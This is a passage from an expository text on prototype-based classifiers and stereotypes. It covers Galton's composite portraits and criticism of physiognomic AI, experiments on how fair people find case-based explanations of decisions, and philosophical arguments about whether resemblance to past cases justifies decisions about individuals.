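| Brown hair | 75 | 75 | 1 | 0 | 67.5 |

Red hair ranks first by the ratio, freckles rank first when the two costs count equally, and brown hair ranks first by a small margin when the separation cost counts a tenth as much as the cluster cost. The cluster cost discourages training from choosing the most extreme stereotype, because a prototype of red hair would leave nine tenths of the class without a close match. However, the penalty for wrong answers discourages a prototype of brown hair, which doesn't help tell the classes apart. A network with ten prototypes for each class could also include prototypes for all three traits.

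The electrocardiogram study by Song and colleagues offers some indirect support. Medical students accepted fewer of the prototypes from a network that had learned them directly from the diagnoses than from the other network, but the two networks also differed in other ways.

A trait can be both typical of a group and distinctive to it. Blond hair, for example, is common among Swedes and distinguishes them from Europeans in general. Bordalo and colleagues prove that each group's most common type is also its most distinctive if the types most common in one group are the least common in the other. But if the order from most to least common is the same in both groups, the most distinctive type in at least one group is not its most common. Many bird species have markings that nearly all their members share and few other birds have. Groups of people tend to overlap much more, so a method that works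 well for bird species may pick unusual people to represent a human group.

Stereotypes and prototypes also affect individuals differently. A person who believes that the Irish have red hair may expect it of an Irish stranger. A network adds points for red hair only if the photograph contains something close to that prototype. A dark-haired Irish person gets fewer points and may be put in the wrong class, but is not treated as having red hair. Someone who looked through the prototypes to learn what the class is like could still come away expecting Irish people to have red hair.

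### Moving people towards an example

Abbasi and colleagues model this expectation mathematically. They represent each member of a stereotyped group as a point p and choose one member, c, as the group's exemplar. Stereotyping moves everyone in the group towards c:

p_α = (1 − α)p + αc

Members of other groups stay where they are. The number α measures how far each person moves, from 0 for no stereotyping to 1 for complete replacement by the exemplar. Suppose three members of a group score 40, 60 and 90 on a test, and the person who scored 40 is the exemplar.

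| True score | Recorded, α = 0 | Recorded, α = 0.5 | Recorded, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| 90 | 90 | 65 | 40 |

If a school admits everyone who scores at least 70, the best student loses their place when α is only 0.5. The three students are still ranked correctly, but the differences between them are half as large. The model can also move only some features. For example, a stereotype about mathematics might change the scores for mathematics but not those for sport.

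So α measures a distortion of the data, which can exist before anyone trains a classifier. Abbasi and colleagues give examples of how it might arise. Developers may leave out features that distinguish members of a group, which makes the members' records look more alike than the people are. Police officers who expect more crime from one group may also watch it more closely and record more of its offences. This second example fits Bordalo and colleagues' model better.

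The two models are closely related. Abbasi and colleagues show that both are linear once the shares in Bordalo and colleagues' model are put on a log scale. In the hair example, the true ratio for red hair is 11 times the ratio for other colours. With θ at 1, the perceived ratio for red hair is 121 times the ratio for other colours. Since 121 is 11 squared, the difference doubles on a log scale. Bordalo and colleagues' model therefore moves groups further apart, whereas the other model moves members of a group closer together.

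Anyone who knew α and c could reverse the distortion exactly, unless α was 1. In practice, nobody can observe the undistorted data, so Abbasi and colleagues assume that the groups would look alike without stereotyping and use the other group as a guide. Suppose the other group's scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, while the stereotyped group's recorded scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The halved spread implies that α is 0.5, and the means then imply an exemplar at 40. Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge that some group differences are real, such as the difference in height between men and women, and in those cases a correction would distort accurate data. They tested their corrections on synthetic data, where the right answer is known.

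ProtoPNet's training similarly shrinks differences within a class in latent space, because the cluster cost pulls part of every photograph towards a prototype of its class. This is harmless when those differences don't matter for the task, as when two photographs of albatrosses need the same label however much the birds differ. But if the classes are groups of people and a later program uses the same latent space to judge individuals, the differences between those individuals may have shrunk.

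### Which errors people find harmful

A developer who wants to remove stereotyped prototypes has to decide which ones are stereotyped. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, show that researchers' guesses can be wrong. They asked 80 people in the United States about the 80 kinds of object in a standard image collection. Each participant judged whether people stereotypically associate some of these objects with women, men or neither.

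More than half of those asked saw a stereotype for only 13 objects, such as handbags and ovens for women and ties and trucks for men, and nobody saw one for 18 others. Earlier researchers had treated a classifier's tendency to detect forks and spoons near women, and keyboards near men, as a sign of stereotyping. But none of the 15 people asked about keyboards or the 17 asked about spoons linked them to either gender, and one person in 26 linked forks to women.

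Wang and colleagues then showed people pages of image search results containing different kinds of errors. If a search for ovens wrongly returns a picture of a woman, the error reinforces a stereotype, while a picture of a man violates one. An error in a search for bowls does neither. Errors that reinforced stereotypes upset people more, especially women, but caused little immediate change in people's beliefs about women or their behaviour towards them.

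Some errors seemed more harmful when they violated a stereotype. When the search wrongly found cosmetics or necklaces in a picture, men tended to find the error more harmful if the picture showed a man. Wang and colleagues suggest that these men may have felt their masculinity was threatened. If developers only tried to minimise reported harm, they would protect this norm about how men should look. The researchers therefore conclude that developers should not use reported harm as their only guide to which errors to fix.

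These experiments did not involve prototypes. Suppose a prototype network labels a bowl "oven" because the woman holding it resembles a woman in a training photograph. The label alone looks like an ordinary mistake, but if the network displayed the matching patches, a user could see that it had used the woman as evidence for the oven. That would help a developer find the shortcut, but it could also make the error more offensive to the person in the picture.

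### Classes that have no typical face

Some categories of people have no common appearance. In *Composite Portraits* (1879), the scientist Francis Galton described how to combine several faces into one photograph. He took pictures of men convicted of murder, manslaughter or violent robbery, lined them up by the eyes and exposed them in turn on the same photographic plate. Each portrait got an equal share of the exposure time, for example ten seconds each for eight portraits. Features that most of the men shared came out dark and sharp, while individual peculiarities left almost no trace. The result was an average face, which is a prototype in Posner and Keele's theory.

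Galton had been looking for criminal types, but his composite portraits of convicts were better looking than the men in them. The men's "special villainous irregularities" had disappeared, and he concluded that the portraits represented "the man who is liable to fall into crime". A simpler explanation is that the convicts had no criminal face in common. Their irregularities differed from man to man, so averaging removed them and left an ordinary face. Galton also found that almost any two faces of similar proportions combine into a convincing portrait, so a convincing portrait is not evidence of a real type.

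The Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso looked for features that distinguished criminals from other people. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *Face Value* (2025), these supposedly included an asymmetric face, a large jaw, prominent brows and mismatched ears. Such differences are easy to find by accident. If someone compares 100 facial features in two groups of men who do not really differ, about five of the comparisons should be statistically significant by chance.

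A prototype network can make the same mistake, because projection gives every class a patch from one of its own training photographs, whether or not the class has a visual basis. If someone labelled faces "honest" or "dishonest" by tossing a coin, a large enough network could memorise the labels and then display a person's jaw as a prototype of dishonesty. Testing the network on new photographs would expose the problem, because it would be right only about half the time.

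That test is not enough if the two classes come from different sources. Galton remarked that his prison photographs were all about the same size and showed the men in much the same position. A network that learned "criminal" from such pictures and "not criminal" from family albums could be highly accurate on new photographs from the same sources just by recognising prison photographs, even if the rectangle on the display surrounded a jaw.

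In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) use the title phrase for software that infers a person's character, abilities, protected status or future from their body or behaviour. They list systems that, according to their makers, can identify future criminals, good employees or psychopaths, or detect sexual orientation or political views. HireVue, whose hiring software had interviewed millions of people, announced in 2021 that it would stop analysing faces but keep analysing intonation and behaviour. Stark and Hutson consider such inferences scientifically baseless and discriminatory, and want lawmakers to ban them.

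Their definition is broad enough to include inferences from voice, gait and heart rate, and they accept that it groups some seemingly harmless technologies with harmful ones. Read literally, it might even cover some medical classifiers. A more useful test for a prototype is whether the image can contain the evidence for the label. An X-ray can show a fracture, and a surgeon can check whether the prototype shows one too, but a face can't show a crime that the person has not committed.

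A network might predict arrests from faces better than chance, because faces give clues to age and sex, and both help to predict arrest in the Florida data that Rudin used. A prototype of a smooth forehead would then be a hidden proxy for youth. A model that used the person's recorded age would make the same inference openly, and the person could check that the age was correct.

A faithful explanation of how a classifier infers character from a face does not make the inference valid. Stark and Hutson argue that notice, consent and human review tend to make these systems look legitimate, and a display of similar faces could do the same. In an article published by McGill University, a writer describes an app that analysed his face and classified him as a "bear", a steady guardian whose broad jaw supposedly showed that he commits for the long term. It also showed him famous people with similar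 faces, including Dwight Eisenhower, Ernest Hemingway and Adele. He admits that the report made him feel pretty good about himself. But even if his jaw does resemble Eisenhower's, the resemblance is not evidence of commitment.

### Whether a real example corrects a biased one

Karolczak and Stefanowski see prototypes as a protection against stereotypes. Drawing on Rosch's work, they argue that people judge by comparison with a typical case whether or not a program shows them one. A loan officer who isn't shown an example will imagine a typical defaulter, and prejudice may shape that image. A prototype from the model's data replaces that image with a concrete example. If the prototype differs from what the officer expected, the surprise should make them examine the decision more carefully.

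They also expect prototypes to expose bad reasoning. In one of their examples, a model predicts financial risk from the applicant's ID number combined with the time of day. People can see that this combination makes no sense without understanding the model. The coloured charts in the skin-lesion photographs show that prototypes can reveal such faults.

Galton defended his composites on similar grounds. He thought that artists who tried to draw a typical face were too easily influenced by a few striking cases, while a photographic composite was mechanically precise. His composites probably represented the photographs better than an artist's impression would have. But they could not show whether "criminal" was a sensible category for faces, and a prototype drawn from a model's data has the same limitation. If police officers or lenders stereotyped people when they created the records in that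 data, the prototype will reflect those stereotypes.

Surprise is also an unreliable sign that a model is wrong, because it depends on what the reader already believes. Suppose a lender has long favoured homeowners over 50, and its model's prototypes of good borrowers all fit that description. An officer with the same preference will find nothing odd about them. If a fairer model then presents a 25-year-old tenant as an example of a good borrower, the officer may become suspicious and overrule a correct decision. Anyone would be surprised to see an ID number used as evidence, but the officer and any like-minded colleague who checks the decision won't be surprised by a model that reflects their own prejudice.

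Karolczak and Stefanowski report no experiment, and they concede that the claimed benefits for human thinking remain largely unproven in demanding real-world settings. Research on stereotypes offers some support. Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, summarise several experiments in which examples that contradicted a stereotype reduced bias. In one, people showed less gender bias in a judgement task after seeing pictures of female surgeons and male nurses. In another, pictures of admired Black celebrities and disliked White people weakened participants' bias on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with good or bad words. A comparison of 17 ways to reduce stereotyped thinking found that methods using examples that contradict stereotypes worked best overall.

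The researchers in these experiments chose examples to contradict a stereotype. A prototype-based classifier selects examples that represent the data or separate the classes, and examples of either kind can confirm the stereotype. The results are therefore stronger evidence for showing people well-chosen examples than for showing them a model's stored prototypes.

An experiment with loan officers could test the two views. The officers would judge past applicants whose outcomes the researchers knew. One group would see no examples, another a single prototype with each decision, and a third several varied ones. The researchers would also ask the officers how common certain traits were among people who defaulted. Suppose 10% of defaulters were under 25 and officers who saw no examples guessed 30%. If those who saw prototypes guessed 15%, the prototypes would have corrected a biased image, as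 Karolczak and Stefanowski expect. If they guessed 50%, the prototypes would have made that image more biased.

The same experiment could estimate α for the officers. Suppose the form leaves out an applicant's savings, and officers who see no prototype guess $4,000. If they guess $6,000 after seeing a prototype with savings of $8,000, they have moved halfway to the prototype, so α is 0.5. The most informative cases would be those where the model is wrong and its prototype matches the officers' stereotype, because nothing surprising about the prototype would alert them to the error.

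Researchers could test, without involving any officers, whether the separation cost makes a network more likely to choose unusual people as prototypes. They could train the same network with and without this cost on images whose features are already labelled, then compare how common each prototype's feature is inside and outside its class.

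## How people judge decisions explained by a similar case

A case-based explanation explains a decision by describing a similar past case and its outcome. For example, an insurer can explain a refusal by telling the customer what happened to a similar earlier customer. Researchers have tested how fair people find such explanations, mostly by describing a decision about someone else and asking participants for a rating.

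### Sarah and Claire

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) describes an imaginary car insurer whose computer sets each customer's premium using personal details and data from a sensor in their car. One customer, Sarah, does not qualify for the cheapest premium. The insurer tells her that the computer relied on thousands of past cases, and that "a similar case to yours is a previous customer, Claire", who had an accident the following year.

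| | Sarah | Claire |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 35 | 38 |
| Years of driving | 17 | 18 |
| Miles per month | 800 | 850 |
| Speeding | About once every two months | Occasionally |
| Driving at night | 20% | 25% |
| Accidents | One in the past, not her fault | One in the following year |

Sarah's similarity to Claire doesn't show that Sarah is likely to have an accident. Suppose the insurer has records of 1,000 drivers like Sarah, and 100 of them had an accident within a year. It could cite any of those 100 to justify the refusal, or any of the other 900 to justify offering her the cheapest premium. Claire's case would be the same whether 100 or 600 of the drivers had accidents.

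Binns and colleagues wrote similar scenarios about loans, promotions, frozen bank accounts and passengers moved off an overbooked flight. Every scenario ended badly for the person, because that is when people are most likely to want an explanation. The researchers compared four styles of explanation. The examples in the table are invented, apart from Claire's.

| Style | What the person learns | Example for Sarah |
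|---|---|---|
| Case-based | A similar past case and its outcome | Claire had an accident |
| Sensitivity | Which changes would have altered the decision | You would have qualified if you drove less at night |
| Input influence | How much each fact counted for or against them | Your night driving counted strongly against you |
| Demographic | Outcomes for people in the same categories | 30% of drivers your age qualify |

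Participants used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with four statements: they understood the process, the computer had considered appropriate factors, the process was fair, and the person deserved the outcome. Before rating these, they rated whether they agreed with the decision itself. Binns and colleagues added this rating because people in early trials had used the other four to express simple agreement with the decision.

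### Seeing one explanation or several

In the first of the three studies, 19 people thought aloud in interviews as they each judged 15 cases. The other two studies were online. In one, 325 people in five equal groups each judged 12 cases. Four groups each saw one style of explanation throughout, and the fifth saw none. In the other, 65 people read about an applicant turned down by four lenders or four insurers, each of which gave a different style of explanation.

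The explanation style made little difference to people who saw only one, though it did significantly affect their ratings of the fairness of the process in the loan cases (p = 0.046) and of the factors considered (p = 0.001). The first result is weak evidence, because the researchers tested several ratings in several settings and could expect an occasional result like it by chance.

The differences were clearer among people who could compare the styles. Explanation style affected their ratings of fairness and of the factors considered for both loans and insurance, with p-values from 0.02 to below 0.001. For loans only, it also affected ratings of whether the person deserved the outcome. Case-based explanations consistently scored lower than sensitivity explanations on these measures, and occasionally lower than the other two styles.

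Binns and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing the same style of explanation get used to it and pay more attention to the facts of each case. In real life, a driver who asks one insurer for a quote sees one explanation, while someone who applies to several lenders may compare the explanations they receive.

Sensitivity explanations may have done well because they show people what they could change. One interviewee approved of a lender that refused a loan but explained that the applicant would have got it with £2,000 more income or a smaller request. Sarah can't learn from Claire's accident what to change. But that can't be the whole reason case-based explanations were rated low, since interviewees complained that demographic explanations gave them nothing to act on either, and those weren't rated low as consistently.

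Fairness ratings correlated more strongly with whether people thought the factors were appropriate (0.60) than with whether they understood the process (0.40). A clearer explanation may therefore do little to make a decision seem fairer to someone who thinks the computer should never have considered a factor such as their gender.

### What the interviewees objected to

In one promotion case, the explanation compared an employee, Jing, with an earlier employee, Joel, who had performed badly. An interviewee said Joel's failure did not mean Jing would fail, because other things might have influenced Joel's performance. Another said nobody knew why John, a past borrower, had not repaid a loan, and that he might have become terminally ill. Both explanations gave the outcome but not its cause, so the interviewees couldn't tell whether the same thing was likely to happen again.

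People also disagreed about what role the example played. One interviewee wanted to know how many previous customers the company had relied on. Another assumed that the computer had looked at many people and that John was only an illustration. This confusion is a fault of the explanation, however good the classifier is. The insurer could reduce it by telling Sarah how many of the drivers like her had accidents.

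But some people object to statistics too. The interviewee who complained of "reducing a human being to a percentage" was objecting to an explanation that used a statistic, not a similar case. It implied that a man could expect to succeed only 20% of the time, and the interviewee thought it ignored his actual ability. Adding a percentage to Claire's story might answer the complaint about relying on a single case but raise this one.

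More information would not have helped some interviewees. One said that a lender should consider whether an applicant can repay, not the characteristics of other people who couldn't. Some were more comfortable when the computer judged people by their own past. One accepted the refusal of a loan to a man on the grounds that he had already shown he could not repay his existing debts. Ratings can show how many people share these views, but not whether resemblance to another person is an adequate reason for a decision.

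### When a low rating is a good sign

In 2019 Jonathan Dodge and colleagues tested the same four styles with about 160 online workers. A model had used real criminal records to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and the workers judged its predictions. They rated case-based explanations as slightly less fair. The difference was in the same direction as in Binns and colleagues' comparison, but the p-values, 0.06 and 0.08, were above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

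Dodge and colleagues also tested whether explanations helped people notice unfairness, both in the model as a whole and in its treatment of certain defendants. Case-based and sensitivity explanations, which describe a single decision, were better at exposing the unfair individual cases, and the advantage was clearest for the sensitivity style. According to *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of such experiments, the input-influence and demographic styles made people more confident that they understood the model, which led them to rate it as fairer.

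A sensitivity explanation might work best because readers can see the problem immediately when told that a defendant would have had a lower risk score had he been White. With a case-based explanation, they have to infer this by comparing two people, and may not notice it if the only past defendant shown is of the same race.

Low fairness ratings can therefore mean that an explanation is helping people recognise unfair decisions. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of XAI* (2023) distinguishes perceived fairness, which is a person's attitude, from formal criteria, such as treating similar people alike. Suppose half of a company's decisions are unfair by such a criterion. With one style of explanation, people rate the fair decisions 4.0 out of 5 on average and the unfair ones 3.9. With another, the averages are 3.8 and 2.4. The first style has the higher overall average, 3.95 compared with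 3.1, but it barely helps people recognise an unfair decision. A company that chose explanations by average rating would choose the less informative style.

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which explanations that helped people see unequal outcomes lowered perceived fairness, and those that helped them see equal outcomes raised it. Binns and colleagues had no independent measure of which of their invented decisions were unfair, so the low ratings for case-based explanations may have been the most accurate.

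Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, offer evidence that similar cases can make people doubt a prediction for good reason. They asked 26 people to judge either whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or what job someone had. Participants first worked alone, then with an AI's predictions. For some predictions, they also saw the two most similar people in the training data, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each.

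Seeing examples of two similar people made participants less likely to accept the AI's wrong predictions, and people with this help did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations that showed how much each feature mattered made participants more likely to accept wrong predictions. The examples helped partly because they could show that the AI was unreliable, for instance when it had been wrong about one of the two people. Copying the correct answer for the most similar person would have given only 60% to 63% accuracy, so participants had to think about the comparison.

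The study was small, 42% of the participants considered themselves experts in machine learning, and it measured decisions rather than perceived fairness. Still, its display differs from Sarah's, which shows only one case that supports the refusal. If the insurer had shown her two similar drivers, including one for whom the computer had wrongly predicted an accident, she would have had a reason to question the decision.

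A change in perceived fairness does not by itself improve decisions. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl found that explanations listing the features behind a recommendation changed how fair people thought it was, and that these perceptions were related to whether they followed it. But the explanations didn't help people tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

### Later experiments in hiring and medicine

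The largest later experiment tested recommendations about job candidates. In *Who Made That Decision and Why?* (2024), each of 3,068 people in the United States read a single scenario and rated it from −3 (extremely unfair) to 3 (extremely fair). The candidate was above or below average, and either a human expert or an AI system made a favourable, neutral or unfavourable recommendation. Some participants saw no explanation. The rest saw either one of the four styles of explanation that Binns and colleagues had used or a new one that reported the results of an audit of the system.

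Participants did not rate case-based explanations as significantly less fair than any other style. After correction for the number of comparisons, they rated the AI's recommendations as significantly fairer with sensitivity or audit explanations than with demographic ones, and no other differences in these ratings were significant. Explanation style accounted for less than 2% of the variation in ratings. This agrees with Binns and colleagues' result for people who saw only one style, but doesn't test their result for people who compared several.

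When the AI gave no explanation, participants rated it as less fair than the human expert. When it gave a case-based explanation, its fairness ratings no longer differed significantly from those of a human who gave no explanation. Participants still found the AI's recommendation harder to understand. A similar case may therefore make a recommendation seem fairer without making it clear, although the lack of a significant difference does not prove that participants considered the two equally fair.

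Refusals may also be a poor setting for comparing explanations. *Who Made That Decision and Why?* describes an earlier experiment in which explanations affected perceived fairness when the outcome was positive, but hardly did when it was negative. Binns and colleagues used only negative outcomes, so their results may not apply to someone who gets the loan or the job.

There is much less evidence from medicine. In an online experiment in Austria, 25 university students judged simulated decisions about health insurance prices and about how urgently patients needed treatment. Each student saw some decisions with no explanation, some with similar and contrasting examples, and some with a list of how important each factor was. They rated how fairly the system treated men and women. Both kinds of explanation raised this rating compared with no explanation, and their effects did not differ significantly.

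Every student in this experiment saw both kinds of explanation, though for different decisions, so it comes closer to a side-by-side comparison. It found no disadvantage for examples, but it had too few participants to rule out a moderate one. It also didn't test sensitivity explanations, the style that had most consistently outscored case-based ones.

In some tasks, the researchers told the students that the system discriminated, for example by charging men 30 euros more than women with similar profiles. The list of important factors still raised the students' ratings of the system's fairness compared with no explanation, but the examples did not. The difference between the two kinds of explanation was not significant, so this is only weak evidence that examples are less likely to hide discrimination. The result for the list does show that an explanation can make people think better of a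 system they have been told is unfair.

None of these experiments had people compare four explanations of the same refusal, so the evidence for Binns and colleagues' clearest finding still comes from 65 people and two kinds of decision.

### Professionals who rejected the idea

People who make such decisions for a living may have different concerns from people who read about them. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 social workers and supervisors who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate in a Colorado county. A model gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The researchers designed several displays to accompany the score, including one that showed the histories of similar families on a shared timeline.

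Some of the staff had said they would like to see similar cases they had dealt with. Others thought this would be too much to take in, since a team spends only five to ten minutes on each case. When they saw the design, they worried that it would lead to poor decisions. Their profession discourages them from basing a decision on past cases that seem similar, because this can lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies.

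Judging families by similar cases could create a self-fulfilling prophecy. The team investigates a family because the authorities removed a child from a similar family. The investigators find problems they would have missed in a family they never visited, and the authorities remove this family's child too. That removal becomes another similar case, which makes an investigation of the next such family more likely.

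A separate program chose the similar families for the display and, unlike the risk model, gave every factor equal weight. Two families could therefore look alike on the timeline because of facts that hardly affected the score. Better matching would fix this, but it would not remove the concern about self-fulfilling prophecies.

Zytek and colleagues left the display out of both the tool and their formal tests, so nobody measured whether it would have made decisions worse. County officials did see a use for it in investigating unusual predictions afterward. Developers have used prototypes in a similar way to find faults in medical classifiers.

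*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested whether information about an AI's overall bias would lead people without legal training to make fairer parole decisions. The experiment used no similar cases, so it can't confirm or contradict Dodge and colleagues' findings. But it measured what people decided, which is more informative than a rating when the aim is to treat prisoners fairly.

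### Onlookers, short texts and invented comparisons

Participants in the experiments above had no stake in the decisions they judged. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), people who learned that an algorithm had decided against them rated its decision-making about one point less fair on a seven-point scale. Learning that the algorithm was biased against particular groups lowered ratings by only about 0.4 points. So Sarah would probably judge the insurer more harshly than a participant who reads about her. The experiments above don't show whether she would also dislike Claire's story more than the other explanations.

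The scenarios were short and simple. Real applicants can ask for more information, appeal or go to another company, and they know things about themselves that a list of six facts leaves out. The four explanation styles also differed in length and in how much information they gave. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that these differences may have affected the ratings.

The explanations were text, and the facts in them were easy to compare, such as 850 miles a month and 800. An applicant shown two faces, or a patient shown two scans, would have to judge a resemblance that the network measured in latent space. In Davoodi and colleagues' experiments, which used images of animals and images of cars, people rejected more than half of such matches. An applicant who sees no resemblance to the other person may consider the decision unfair before asking whether resemblance should count.

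None of the experiments used a prototype network. Binns and colleagues wrote their explanations themselves and did not address how faithfully an explanation conveys a model's logic. Chen, Liao and colleagues' study showed real people as the similar cases, but a separate program selected them to accompany an ordinary model's predictions.

If Claire were a prototype in such a network, the insurer could truthfully tell Sarah that her similarity to Claire had counted against her. Some people might prefer this explanation because it accurately describes the decision. Others might object more strongly, because Claire would be one of the few people the computer had compared Sarah with, rather than an illustration drawn from thousands of cases.

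## Whether resemblance is an adequate reason for a decision about a person

Suppose a lender refuses Maya a loan because her application closely matches that of Tom, a past borrower who defaulted. The lender's program compared their ages, postcodes, occupations and incomes. The lender also holds Maya's account records, which show that she repaid an earlier loan on time, but the program doesn't use them. Of the ten past borrowers most like her, six defaulted, including Tom.

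Some participants in experiments on case-based explanations thought a lender should consider whether the applicant can repay, not what other people did. Philosophers usually express this objection by saying that the lender has failed to treat the applicant as an individual. They disagree about what treating someone as an individual means, and some doubt that anyone has a duty to do so.

### Evidence about Maya and evidence about people like her

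Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, discusses a case with the same odds. A taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night. She can't see its colour, but six out of ten taxis in town belong to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab. The probability that Red Cab caused the accident is therefore 60%, and an American civil court usually requires only that a claim be more probable than not. Yet most people hesitate to make Red Cab pay.

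The unease persists even when the probability is higher. In another of Thomson's cases, Tice fires 95 pellets at a man and Simonson, acting independently, fires five. One pellet kills him, and nobody can tell whose it was. Thomson sympathises with people who would not convict Tice of murder on a 95% probability, although over two thirds of the judges in a survey she cites took "beyond a reasonable doubt" to mean 95% or less. Ross notes that psychologists have confirmed this reluctance to rely on statistical evidence, which they call the Wells effect, and that philosophers have proposed many explanations.

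Thomson attributes this to a lack of individualised evidence, by which she means evidence with the right causal connection to the event. A witness who saw a red taxi would supply it, because the taxi's colour would have caused what the witness saw. Evidence that Red Cab's drivers had got drunk at a company party that evening would also qualify, since the party could have caused the accident. The share of red taxis in town has no such connection, so a jury that relied on it could reach the right verdict only by luck.

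By this test, Tom's default is not individualised evidence about Maya. It won't cause her to default, and nothing suggests that the same cause would affect them both. It would count as evidence if Tom had defaulted because a factory closed and Maya worked there too. Maya's own missed payments would also count if the shortage of money behind them could lead to a default. The lender would therefore have to look for causes of default in Maya's own circumstances, and statistics could help it find them. Thomson accepts statistics as individualised evidence when they point to a cause, as when the racial make-up of a workforce suggests that the employer intends to discriminate.

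A jury decides what a defendant did, whereas a lender has to predict what Maya will do. Thomson's discussion of a lottery is closer to the lender's problem. If Bert holds five of the hundred tickets, a friend can tell him that he will probably lose. But the friend should not say "I know you will lose" if Bert might throw his tickets away as a result. Similarly, the lender can say that borrowers like Maya often default, but not that she will. Thomson adds that people need firmer grounds when a mistake would do more harm than failing to act. If this also applies to credit, a lender needs better evidence to refuse a loan that would keep Maya in her home than to refuse her a phone contract.

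### Whether anyone can avoid generalising

Frederick Schauer doubts that it is wrong, or even plausibly wrong, to rely on a statistically sound generalisation that has exceptions (*Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, 2003, quoted in Beeghly's *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, 2018). *Differences That Make a Difference* similarly describes profiling as a universal feature of human thought.

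If an officer reviewed Maya's account records instead of the program, her repaid loan would reassure the officer only because people who repay one loan usually repay the next, which is a generalisation about other borrowers. A scoring formula that never mentions Tom also depends on other borrowers, since its weights come from their records. If Schauer is right, Maya can't demand a decision free of comparisons, but she can ask how reliable the comparison is.

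Tom's case alone is not enough to generalise from reliably. Six defaults among ten borrowers are better evidence, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A close match can also seem more informative than it is. Thomson imagines a witness who saw a one-legged, left-handed, bald and very tall man commit a murder. Only one man in ten million fits this description, and the defendant, Mullins, does. But if there are a billion men in the world, a hundred of them fit, and the probability that Mullins is the murderer is 1%.

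Beeghly gives an example in which judging by group membership seems harmless. A five-year-old who has lost her mother in a grocery shop sees a stranger in a uniform, takes them for an employee and expects them to help. If judging people by their apparent group were always wrong, the child would have done something wrong, which Beeghly calls the problem of absurdity. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and Benjamin Eidelson both try to avoid this problem by defining more narrowly what it means to treat someone as an individual.

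### Using everything the lender knows

Lippert-Rasmussen's 2011 definition, which Beeghly quotes, says that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, which can include statistics, to decide how to treat them. Maya's lender doesn't meet this definition because it ignores the account records it already holds. If the program also used those records and still found her closest to Tom, the lender could refuse her and meet the definition.

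Adding data to a prototype network may not be enough, though. Training pulls members of a class together in latent space, so the program could take in Maya's repayment record and still lose most of what distinguishes her from Tom. The definition doesn't specify how much a fact must affect a decision to have "informed" it.

Beeghly has two further objections. In the first, a man on a bus passes a gay rights protest and thinks of the protesters as degenerates. If he grew up in an isolated sect and has no reasonable access to better information, he satisfies the definition, although his judgement is plainly wrong. Similarly, a lender that kept few records could satisfy the definition more easily, because it would have less information to consider. Her second objection is that the definition applies equally to a cup. Someone who ignores available information about a cup in her cupboard fails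 to treat it as an individual, but wrongs nobody. Some other principle must explain why failing to treat Maya as an individual would wrong her.

### Giving weight to Maya's choices

Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, looks for that principle in respect for autonomy, a person's capacity to direct their own life. In his view, people may generalise about others as long as they show this respect. Beeghly sets out two conditions for it in Eidelson's 2016 version of the view. First, the lender must give reasonable weight to available and relevant evidence of how Maya has used her autonomy to shape her life. Second, when it judges her choices, it must not belittle her ability to make them. *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* describes the first condition as taking due account of what a person's "self-defining choices" reveal.

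Maya's repayment of her earlier loan is evidence of this kind, and so is a decision to take an evening job to clear her debts. Her age is not, and her postcode is at best weak evidence. A refusal that ignored her repayments would therefore fail Eidelson's test, but one based on how she had managed her money could pass, even if the lender also showed her Tom's case.

The three tests can give different answers about the same fact. Suppose Maya has a large debt from an unexpected illness. The debt could cause a default, so it would count as evidence about her under Thomson's test. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition would require the lender to consider the debt if it was relevant and available. But the debt reveals little about her choices, so Eidelson's first condition gives the lender no reason to weigh it.

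Eidelson's condition on belittling people affects how the lender may reason. A lender who thinks "Six in ten borrowers like you default" can still accept that Maya is free to be one of the other four, but a lender who thinks "People like you can't help getting into debt" denies her that freedom. Beeghly similarly distinguishes expecting a woman to pick up a baby because women tend to love babies from expecting it because biology leaves her no choice.

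A lender that uses a prototype network may be unable to show that it meets either condition, because it can't tell from a short distance in latent space whether Maya matched Tom on her choices or on her postcode.

### What else has to be wrong

Beeghly argues that Eidelson's conditions also fail to show what the man on the bus does wrong. He can't learn about the protesters' lives as he rides past, and he may believe that they chose freely but badly, which doesn't deny their ability to choose. She concludes that failing to treat people as individuals explains only some wrongful stereotyping, and only with the support of a deeper objection, such as disrespect.

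Her conclusion about stereotypes also clarifies Maya's case. If Maya's postcode stands in for her race, her complaint is about discrimination. If the program has no prototype of a reliable borrower like her, it may wrongly reject a whole group. Both are good objections, however we define being treated as an individual. If neither applies, Maya can still object that the lender ignored her repaid loan and denied her credit as a result. "You compared me with Tom" is a weak objection by itself, because any lender has to learn from past borrowers.

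A hearing before a loan officer could bring in facts that nobody had recorded. Maya might explain that she is about to start a better-paid job. The hearing could be worthwhile even if the refusal stood, because it also affects how the lender treats her. Binns and colleagues distinguish whether decision-makers treat people with dignity and respect from whether the process and its outcome are fair.

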